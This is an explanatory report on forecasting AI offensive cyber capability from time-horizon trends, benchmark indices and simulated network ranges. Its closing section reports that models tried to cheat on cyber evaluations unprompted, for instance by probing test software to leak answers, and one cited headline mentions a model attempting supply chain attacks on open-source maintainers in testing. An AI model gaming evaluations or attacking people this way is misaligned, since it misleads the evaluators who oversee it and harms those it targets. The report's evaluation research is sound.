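# Can compute, data and algorithmic progress be sustained, and how far can AI cyber capability trends be extrapolated?

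## What does it mean to extrapolate a cyber capability trend?

AI systems can now carry out many of the tasks that make up a cyberattack or a security audit, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out how to exploit it, and moving between computers on a network. Testers measure how hard these tasks can get before the systems start to fail, and that limit has risen fast. Extrapolating the trend means fitting a curve to past measurements and reading off its value at a future date.

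The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, tracks growth in AI cyber capability to help governments prepare. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and that by February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Anyone who bases a security budget or a law on either estimate assumes that the causes of past growth will persist.

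### How a model learns, and how an agent works

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights) that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run enormous amounts of text through the network, and after each poor guess an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science. The result is a base model with broad knowledge of the subjects people have written about, including programming languages and known software flaws.

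Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. They give it a task, let it make an attempt, and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Many cyber tasks can also be checked this way, because a program can test whether an exploit gained access to the system. A task with an automatic check is called a reinforcement learning environment.

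A model alone only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add software, usually called a scaffold, that connects it to tools. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) describes a simple scaffold. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on an isolated computer and returns the output as text, and the model uses that output to write its next command. When the record of this exchange grows too long for the model to take in at once, a summary replaces the older part. In the study's short cyber tasks, the agent must submit a "flag", a secret string that it can normally read only after breaking into the target. A program checks the string against the right answer, so no human has to judge whether the attack worked.

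Longer tasks require more than applying a known technique. In a test that AISI reported in December 2026, agents had to take over the research section of a simulated company network. They started on one machine and had no password for the network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. The median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, which are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

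### Time horizon, reliability threshold, token budget

Fitting a trend to task difficulty requires a unit of difficulty. METR, a research non-profit that works mainly on software tasks, measures difficulty by the time humans take to complete a task, and AISI does the same for cyber tasks.

Suppose a restaurant wants to know how good a trainee cook is. The head chef sorts the menu by how long each dish takes an experienced cook, then has the trainee make every dish several times. The trainee gets four out of five of the 20-minute dishes right, but only half of the 80-minute ones. The trainee's time horizon is 20 minutes at a reliability threshold of 80%, and 80 minutes at 50%. If six months later the trainee gets four out of five of the 40-minute dishes right, the 80% horizon has doubled, and its doubling time is six months. The restaurant also rations gas. A trainee who runs out of gas with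 the stew half done fails the dish partly because of the ration. For an AI agent, the ration is the token budget, the cap on how many tokens it may read and write in one attempt.

The calculation behind the real figures runs along the same lines. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the testers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, for the most part by paying professionals to do it against the clock. They run the agent on each task several times. Then they fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the probability of success for any task length, and look up the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. With task length on a logarithmic scale the curve is

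$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the human time a task takes, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/k}$. For the trainee cook $k$ is 1, which is why the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one.

AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in AISI's own collection. This estimate depends on both the token budget and the type of task. The GPT-6.2 Astra run used about 29 times as many tokens as this budget allows, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that a low score under a tight cap may reflect the cap rather than the model's ability. METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires an agent to look at a screen than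 for software tasks.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time for which a machine can work alone. The 15.4 hours that the agent spent inside AISI's simulated network are therefore not a time horizon. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't have an even chance of completing every two-hour task. METR's agent built on GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a manager can't hand over every task just because it falls below the horizon, especially where one failure in five is too many.

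### What the choice of doubling time does to a forecast

An exponential trend has a simple formula. If the horizon today is $H_0$ and the doubling time is $D$ months, the horizon after $t$ months is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/D}$$

Over 24 months, a task length that doubles every 8 months doubles three times and grows 8-fold. One that doubles every 4.7 months doubles about 5.1 times (24/4.7) and grows about 34-fold. Starting from 16 minutes, the slower trend leads to tasks of a little over two hours and the faster one to tasks of more than nine hours, a full working day for an expert.

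| Months ahead | Growth, doubling every 8 months | Growth, doubling every 4.7 months | Ratio of the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 2.1 |
| 24 | 8 times | 34 times | 4.3 |
| 36 | 23 times | 202 times | 8.9 |

Planners may find the gap easier to grasp as a delay. The slower trend takes until month 41 to reach the level that the faster trend reaches in month 24, a delay of almost a year and a half. AISI made these two estimates three months apart, using the same kind of test, and each was a reasonable summary of the data at the time.

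### A line without causes

The formula's only input is the date, which is a proxy for several things that grew over the same period and may have made models better at finding software flaws. The formula doesn't show which of them mattered or how long each can keep growing. AISI likewise says its own curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

Much of the growth comes from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips.

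Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-5 beats its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on a range of tests, even though it probably took less compute to train. The report also cites an estimate that methods become about 3 times more efficient each year, though the data are consistent with anything from 2 to 6 times.

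Researchers combine training compute and algorithmic progress into a single quantity called effective compute. It is training compute multiplied by an algorithmic multiplier, which measures how much more each operation achieves than it did in a base year. If training compute grows 5 times a year and the multiplier 3 times, effective compute grows 15 times a year. Suppose growth in training compute slowed to 2.5 times a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds the computing power of newly sold AI chips growing. Effective compute could still grow 15 times a year, but only if the multiplier's growth doubled to 6 times a year, the top of the estimated range. Faster growth in one driver can therefore make up for slower growth in the other without changing the trend on a chart of time horizons. The trend would slow later if the faster growth could not be sustained.

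Data is another input, and the concept of effective compute assumes there is enough of it. Larger training runs need more text, and reinforcement learning needs more tasks with automatic checks.

Inference compute also falls outside the product. This is the computation a finished model uses while working on a task, and it grows when the model writes out long chains of reasoning or when testers allow longer attempts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from inference compute and the later stages of training, and less from making models bigger. A fixed token budget keeps only part of the growth in inference compute out of a measured trend, because a larger model generally performs more operations per token.

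A good fit to past data cannot settle whether the drivers of a trend will last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses three older technologies as analogies for where AI may stand in 2030. The computing power of chips doubled roughly every two years for five decades. DNA sequencing improved even faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020, as new techniques replaced old ones. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. A forecast made in 1960 from past aircraft speeds would have been wrong despite decent data, because those data did not reveal the practical limits of flight. The same caution applies to AISI's December 2026 statement, quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), that there is "currently no evidence" of a coming slowdown. The statement fairly describes the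 measurements, but a shortage of chips or data may not show up in test scores until it begins to slow progress.

### Four ways of judging whether a trend will last

The simplest method is to extend the line anyway. It needs few assumptions, it rests on things that people have observed, and it has done reasonably well in neighbouring fields such as chip-making. Separate trend lines can also check one another. The weakness, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out, is that the method assumes continuity and so cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. (Their review, from the research organisation RAND, is itself a product of the technology: language models did most of the drafting and human researchers checked the facts.)

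Analysts can instead examine each possible bottleneck, such as the supply of chips, electricity, data and money. AISI's leaders took this approach in a letter to the British prime minister in November 2026, which according to Inc. Russia listed shortages of computing power and new training data among the possible limits on progress. Much of the evidence is visible in advance, because a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, so the sites that will open in 2028 are already under construction or on order. Forecasts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggest that the largest training runs could use 125 times as much compute by 2030 before energy, chips or data limit them. But such a study can only show that growth is possible. Investors may still decline to fund it, and OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with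 what its scale predicted. A study of known bottlenecks also can't account for unforeseen ones, or for workarounds that haven't been invented yet.

Estimating how much a shortage would matter requires a model of how inputs produce outputs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build one for software tasks by treating the time horizon as a function of effective compute. Unlike a trend line alone, such a model can be used to estimate what would happen if inputs changed, and building it requires stating assumptions that others can challenge. The forecast then depends mostly on those assumptions. For instance, Whitfill and colleagues assume that better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, and that the number of researchers does not limit progress, so a reader who rejects this premise has little reason to accept their forecast.

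Another method is to ask forecasters, either by surveying experts or by using platforms where many people post probabilities and build up a track record. People can consider factors that don't fit into an equation, such as a change in the law or investors losing confidence, and the platforms have done well on precise questions about the near future. Forecasts are less reliable when the questions are vaguer or look further ahead. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The two questions differ, but it is hard to believe that the difference accounts for a 69-year gap. Forecasters also see the same published trend lines as everyone else, and Whitfill and colleagues calibrate their model on the past growth of time horizons. When several of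 these methods agree, the agreement may come partly from shared measurements.

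## How fast have AI cyber capabilities grown?

Public estimates of cyber time horizons come mainly from AISI and Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. Their estimates of the doubling time since 2024 range from 4.7 to 5.7 months. Other testers combine scores from many benchmarks or test agents on simulated networks. Those results are hard to convert into doubling times, but they matter because the tasks AISI uses to calculate time horizons are too easy for the strongest models of 2026.

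### AISI's time horizons

AISI calculates its horizons from its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks. Each requires the agent to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, for instance by reverse engineering a program or attacking a web application. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

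The 8-month doubling time appeared in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. In early 2023 the best models had an even chance of completing cyber tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025 they had the same chance on tasks that take an expert over an hour. AISI described 8 months as an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter. On AISI's apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with under a year in the field, models succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts in late 2023. Two years later the best models succeeded half the time. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience.

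The February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months covers a period starting in late 2024, with the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. AISI presents the new figure as an acceleration, and it probably is one. But the data in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* go back to early 2023, so some of the drop from 8 months to 4.7 may come from leaving out the slower early years. The shorter figure is the better guide if reasoning models changed the pace for good, but the longer period is also worth considering if they gave a one-time boost.

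Two models then beat both trends by a wide margin. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group of partners in April 2026, completed all six of the suite's longest tasks (eight hours or more) on every attempt, within the cap of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the cap. These results leave the two models' time horizons poorly defined. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, testers need tasks that the model fails reasonably often, and the suite has hardly any left for these two. AISI wrote in May 2026 that it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. As of late November, AISI's blog listed no later post devoted to the doubling time, so the best-documented series of cyber time horizons in effect ends with these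 two models.

### Peters and Lyptus Research

The earliest of these estimates comes from a single-author study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), which applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks. The tasks would take a human expert anywhere from half a second to 25 hours. Across models from the previous five years, the 50% horizon doubled about every 5 months, reaching 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025.

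Peters called this a rough research note and acknowledged its weaknesses. Each model got only one attempt at each task, and Peters relied heavily on AI to estimate how long the tasks take humans. All the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag hacking contests, which test real skills but cover a small part of what attackers do.

The follow-up was the 2026 Lyptus study, whose human task times are better supported. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts. The tasks came from seven benchmarks, according to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, a summary of a newsletter by Jack Clark. Two of those benchmarks, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, use real software vulnerabilities rather than competition puzzles. Lyptus found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months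 since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

The longer trend can be checked against individual models. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, from early 2026, had horizons of roughly three hours with a budget of two million tokens. That is a 360-fold increase, or about 8.5 doublings, over seven years, which is one doubling every 9.9 months. The two newest models are also above both fitted lines, so even the 5.7-month trend slightly underestimated their horizons when Lyptus published it.

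Peters estimated that horizons doubled about every 5 months, using five years of models, while Lyptus estimated 9.8 months using seven years. The two studies must rate old models very differently. Doubling every 5 months for five years means 12 doublings, or about 4,000-fold growth. Counting back from a 6-minute horizon at that rate gives the models of 2020 a horizon of about a tenth of a second, while Lyptus gives the even older GPT-2 half a minute. Estimates of the long-run doubling time therefore depend a good deal on how generously testers score systems that could do almost nothing.

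The studies also disagree about current models. At the same 50% threshold, Peters put the best models of mid-2025 at 6 minutes, while AISI put them at over an hour. Peters had anchored many of his estimates of human times on completion times from a benchmark called Cybench. When a commenter objected that these were not comparable with ordinary human times, Peters (2025) agreed that this could be a significant reason why his horizons were so much lower than METR's for software. Combining the studies into one series would therefore be misleading. Going from Peters's 6 minutes to Lyptus's three hours would mean thirtyfold growth in about eight months, or a doubling every seven weeks, which neither study supports. The growth rate within one study is more trustworthy than the level, because an error that makes every human time too short by the same factor lowers all the horizons but doesn't change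 the doubling time.

### The same pace in software

METR's software tasks are a useful comparison because finding and exploiting flaws draws on many of the same skills as programming. AISI found that METR's 80% time horizons for leading models have doubled every 4.2 months since OpenAI's o1-preview in late 2024. Including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time to 4 months. METR's first estimate, which inspired Peters's work, was about 7 months.

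In all three series, the recent doubling time is about three-fifths of the older or longer-run estimate: 4.7 months versus 8 at AISI, 5.7 versus 9.8 at Lyptus, and 4.2 versus 7 for software. This makes it unlikely that the speed-up is a quirk of one set of tasks. But it is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations, because mostly the same few leading models determine the trend in all three. If reasoning training made those models better at long chains of work of any kind, all three series would speed up at about the same time, and all three would slow together if that source of improvement ran out.

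### Combining many benchmarks into one score

Most cyber benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, which is hard to read as a trend because scores barely move while the tasks are too hard, then rise quickly, then level off once the tasks are too easy. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, the best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a security company that tests leading models. Most models stayed below 25% through late 2024, and the steep climb came in the second half of 2025. Mythos Preview nearly saturated the benchmark in April 2026. On the hardest of Irregular's private tasks, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Peters notes that OpenAI's scores on its version of CVE-Bench rose from 40% to 80% between August and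 November 2025.

Epoch AI tries to get around this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. For Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June, the group gathered about fifteen of them and calculated a cyber version of its general capabilities index, the Cyber-ECI. The general index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

$$s_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

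where $C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $a_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models can then be compared even if they took different tests, provided that other models link those tests together.

The curve runs from 0 to 100%, so Epoch AI had to estimate the highest possible score on benchmarks with impossible tasks. ExploitGym, for example, has 898 real vulnerabilities, and a model must use each one to run code of its own choosing. The benchmark's creators think that only 60 to 70% of the vulnerabilities allow this, so Epoch AI sets the highest possible score at 65%. Setting it anywhere from 50% upwards gives similar results.

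The index has risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025, so a new model's lead can be measured as the number of months before the line would have reached its score. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). As a rough illustration, if Mythos Preview were also 7 months ahead of AISI's trend, in which time horizons double every 4.7 months, its time horizon would be 2.8 times what the trend predicted, or 1.6 to 6.8 times across the interval.

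Mythos Preview clearly outperforms GPT-5.5 on newer and harder tests such as ExploitGym, though some observers had doubted that it was any better. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on policy for offensive AI, cites AISI's April results on expert-level tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Epoch AI offers a convincing explanation for the close results in such comparisons. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated.

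The Cyber-ECI is weighted heavily towards one skill, writing exploits for known flaws. Only one of its benchmarks is explicitly about defence. It also includes AISI's capture-the-flag scores and simulated-network results, as well as two sets of runs by Lyptus, so it isn't an independent check on either organisation. It does, however, measure the two models that AISI's narrow suite could no longer measure well.

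### From two steps to a complete attack

Taking over a network requires many actions in sequence, and an early mistake can make the later ones fail. AISI tests whether AI agents can do this on cyber ranges, simulated networks with a planned chain of attack steps. "The Last Ones" imitates a small corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 14 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system and has 7 steps. In both, the agent starts with a foothold in the network, and no defender tries to stop it.

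AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of a 32-step attack, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8, almost six times as many in 18 months. Because the steps aren't equally hard and there are only 32 of them, the doubling time these averages imply, about seven months, means little. For example, the best single run completed 22 steps, over two-thirds of the total, but those steps would take a human only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the full attack. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps out of 7.

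Two months later, in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI points out that it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's April results and 3 of 10 in its May results.

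These later runs had up to 100 million tokens, ten times the budget used for the averages of 1.7 and 9.8 steps. The larger budget explains part of the contrast but not all of it, because AISI had also given Opus 4.6 and other earlier models up to 100 million tokens, and none of them had completed either range.

### Models released since June 2026

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was a modest improvement on Mythos Preview. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which measures how often an agent completes a whole attack scenario, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark had scored 0%. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the scores different developers report are comparable. If nothing else had come out that year, the spring jump would have looked like a one-off followed by a return to ordinary progress.

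Results from OpenAI's next models make that reading hard to defend. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, scored 27% on CyScenarioBench, and GPT-6 Astra, from September, scored 59%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular also tested both on FrontierCyber, where models look for unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests that difficulty for humans is only a rough guide to difficulty for a model. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "elite" category. GPT-6 Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In June, Epoch AI had counted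 ExploitBench among the new benchmarks that were still hard enough to distinguish between models.

The simulated company network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in November is a third AISI range, Zero Energy, which is much harder than the other two. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and deliberately included no route to the goal. Experts from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete path either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-5.6 Sol, only two months older than GPT-6 Astra, failed every time.

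The test was easier than AISI intended. According to Help Net Security, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal servers from their starting machine without first breaking into the outer ones. This weakens any claim about what the Astra models can do to a hardened network from outside. It matters less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, provided that all three models faced the same faulty router. Going from no successes to 11 out of 11 is a large change for two months, even on a flawed test. Still, we can't calculate a growth rate from a range that models either solve or don't, and nobody knows how many doublings separate The Last Ones from Zero Energy.

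Few organisations have tested more models than AISI, yet it underestimated progress in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released that year would solve Zero Energy. AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. A forecast that the 4.7-month trend would slow in 2026 would have been even less accurate.

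Cyber capabilities have also grown in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026 AISI reported that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cyber tests as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Lyptus independently put the gap at 5.7 months. AISI cautions that the narrower gap doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

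The table lists the measured rates. The time-horizon figures are doubling times, while the Cyber-ECI figures are leads over a straight-line trend, so the two can't be averaged.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time or lead over trend |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow cyber suite, estimate of November 2025 | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | Doubling every 8 months (upper bound) |
| AISI, narrow cyber suite, 80% reliability, 2.5M tokens | Late 2024 to February 2026 | Doubling every 4.7 months; Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded the trend |
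| Peters, five benchmarks, 50% reliability | Five years to mid-2025 | Doubling about every 5 months |
| The Decoder on Lyptus Research, 291 tasks, 50% reliability | 2019 to early 2026 | Doubling every 9.8 months |
| The Decoder on Lyptus Research, same tasks | 2024 to early 2026 | Doubling every 5.7 months |
| METR's software tasks as read by AISI, 80% reliability | Late 2024 to spring 2026 | Doubling every 4.2 months (4 with Mythos Preview) |
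| Epoch AI, Cyber-ECI, Mythos Preview | Against the trend since early 2025 | About 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13) |
| Epoch AI, Cyber-ECI, GPT-5.5 | Against the trend since early 2025 | About 3 months ahead (90% interval 1 to 5) |

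## How much can the fitted trend lines be trusted?

Estimating a doubling time takes four steps: timing human experts on the tasks, running the models on them, fitting a success curve to each model, and fitting an exponential to the time horizons of the best models. An error in an early step carries through to the doubling time. Most of the published checks concern METR's software tasks, because METR releases its data and code. AISI applies the same basic method to cyber tasks, so its trend could have the same kinds of error, though perhaps not to the same degree.

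### How long does a task take a human?

AISI has human timings for only a minority of its tasks, including just a few of the six that run eight hours or longer. METR (2026) similarly reported human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks in that length range in its enlarged suite of 228. Human times are therefore least certain for the long tasks, which matter most for estimating the newest models' time horizons.

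*Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results* (METR, 2026) estimates that about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimated lengths fall within a factor of 4. Averaging several people's timings reduces the error, but many of the longest tasks have not been timed.

These errors probably make the longest tasks, as a group, look longer than they are, because a task can end up in that group when someone overestimates its length. When METR capped all task lengths at 8 hours, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%. METR also tried a more elaborate correction, in which it added extra noise to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though METR puts little weight on the exact figure and can't rule out any reduction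 from zero to 60%.

Errors in the human times distort the doubling time if they grow with task length, but not if they affect all times equally. Suppose the times are right for tasks near the oldest model's horizon and twice too long for tasks near the newest model's. Over the roughly 15 months behind AISI's 4.7-month estimate, horizons doubled about 3.2 times. One of those doublings would come from the error, and the true doubling time would be nearly 7 months.

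Even when measured exactly, the time a task takes people doesn't establish how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that this roughly holds over most of the range, but that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

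Nguyen and Fithian's version predicts results on unseen tasks better than the best of METR's own methods, but they do not challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' underlying abilities without converting them to human time, the points almost coincided with METR's original chart. That chart may therefore be a fair record of ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are off. It is unknown whether cyber tasks have a similar flat stretch. If they do, it could matter a good deal, because AISI's 16-minute horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls in the range where METR's tasks show one.

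### From passes and failures to a horizon

The next steps turn a table of passes and failures into one number per model. The standard method, maximum likelihood, finds the horizon and slope that make the observed results most probable. It heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, and the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. Models sometimes fail these tasks, so the fit flattens the whole curve to make those failures less improbable, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

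A model's fitted 50% time horizon can fall even if the model does better on some tasks and no worse on the rest. METR showed this by altering the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

An outright mistake had a similar effect. Until March 2026, METR's software penalized steep slopes, a common way to keep a fit stable, but METR had set the penalty too high, which made the curves too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it exaggerated growth. METR's correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of about four months, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress, which is too little to change the overall conclusion.

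Choosing a different curve can matter more. METR tried about ten alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks and curves with no fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. AISI's 80% threshold therefore keeps strong models within range of the tests for longer, but makes the result depend more on the assumed curve.

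METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in either direction. About 15% of its tasks are public, and without them the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to a little over 7. Almost all of the difference comes from a few machine-learning research tasks at which Opus 4.6 happens to excel. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised answers. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, someone who co-wrote METR's original paper says that the team made about as few tasks as it could while keeping acceptable error bars.

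Running a model on the same task many times doesn't make up for a shortage of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% of sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all failures if attempts were independent. The actual share is 83%. Once a model has passed a task a couple of times, further passes add little information about how it would do on other tasks of that length.

### When a model solves the longest tasks

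Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, which take an expert between 8 and 12 hours. The results therefore can't show at what task length its reliability starts to decline, or how steep the decline is.

Suppose Mythos Preview's true success rate on 12-hour cyber tasks is 95%. Under the logistic formula, its 80% horizon is 20 hours if success falls off steeply with task length ($k = 3$) and 57 hours if it falls off gently ($k = 1$). If the true rate is 99%, those horizons become 35 hours and 297 hours. A perfect record on six tasks is compatible with all four answers. A longer horizon would only make that record more likely, so the record sets no upper bound on the horizon. This is why AISI's error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 extend so far upward.

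The lower bound is weaker than the perfect record suggests. A model able to solve 61% of all such tasks would have about a 5% chance of solving six drawn at random, and repeated attempts at the same six would add only slightly to the evidence. The shorter tasks provide more evidence, and AISI has good grounds for saying that both models beat the earlier trend, but it can't say by how much. AISI made the 4.7-month estimate before it had reported on either model, and updating it would require horizons that its tests can't measure precisely.

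Other testers have run out of hard tasks too. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, calls the public cyber benchmarks useless and says his company's agents surpassed all of them within four weeks. Armadin has a reason to dismiss public tests because it sells AI-driven attack testing, but the saturation of Cybench and AISI's suite supports him.

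Adding longer tasks is an obvious remedy, but it is expensive because it means paying experts to work for days on each one. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that longer tasks may not follow the relationship between human time and difficulty found so far. Beyond the current range, difficulty could rise unusually slowly with human time, so that horizons grow rapidly with little gain in ability, or unusually quickly, so that horizons stall while ability keeps improving.

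METR has reviewed other ways of scoring. Testers can give partial scores rather than just a pass or fail, and ask how long a human would need to reach the same score, which extracts more information from each task. Where AI beats people at every level of spending, testers can compare how much each costs to reach a given result. These measures may work well for new tests, but if an existing series switches to a new measure, readers can't tell whether growth sped up or slowed down at the changeover.

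### Cheating changes what counts as a success

AISI calls it cheating when a model takes a shortcut to a task's goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. The term doesn't imply an intention to deceive. Common examples are looking up the solution on the internet and probing the test software to see whether it will leak the answer.

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model examined had tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests without being prompted. According to The Decoder, the rate ranged from 7.8% of test attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used another language model to flag suspicious behaviour and it may have missed some.

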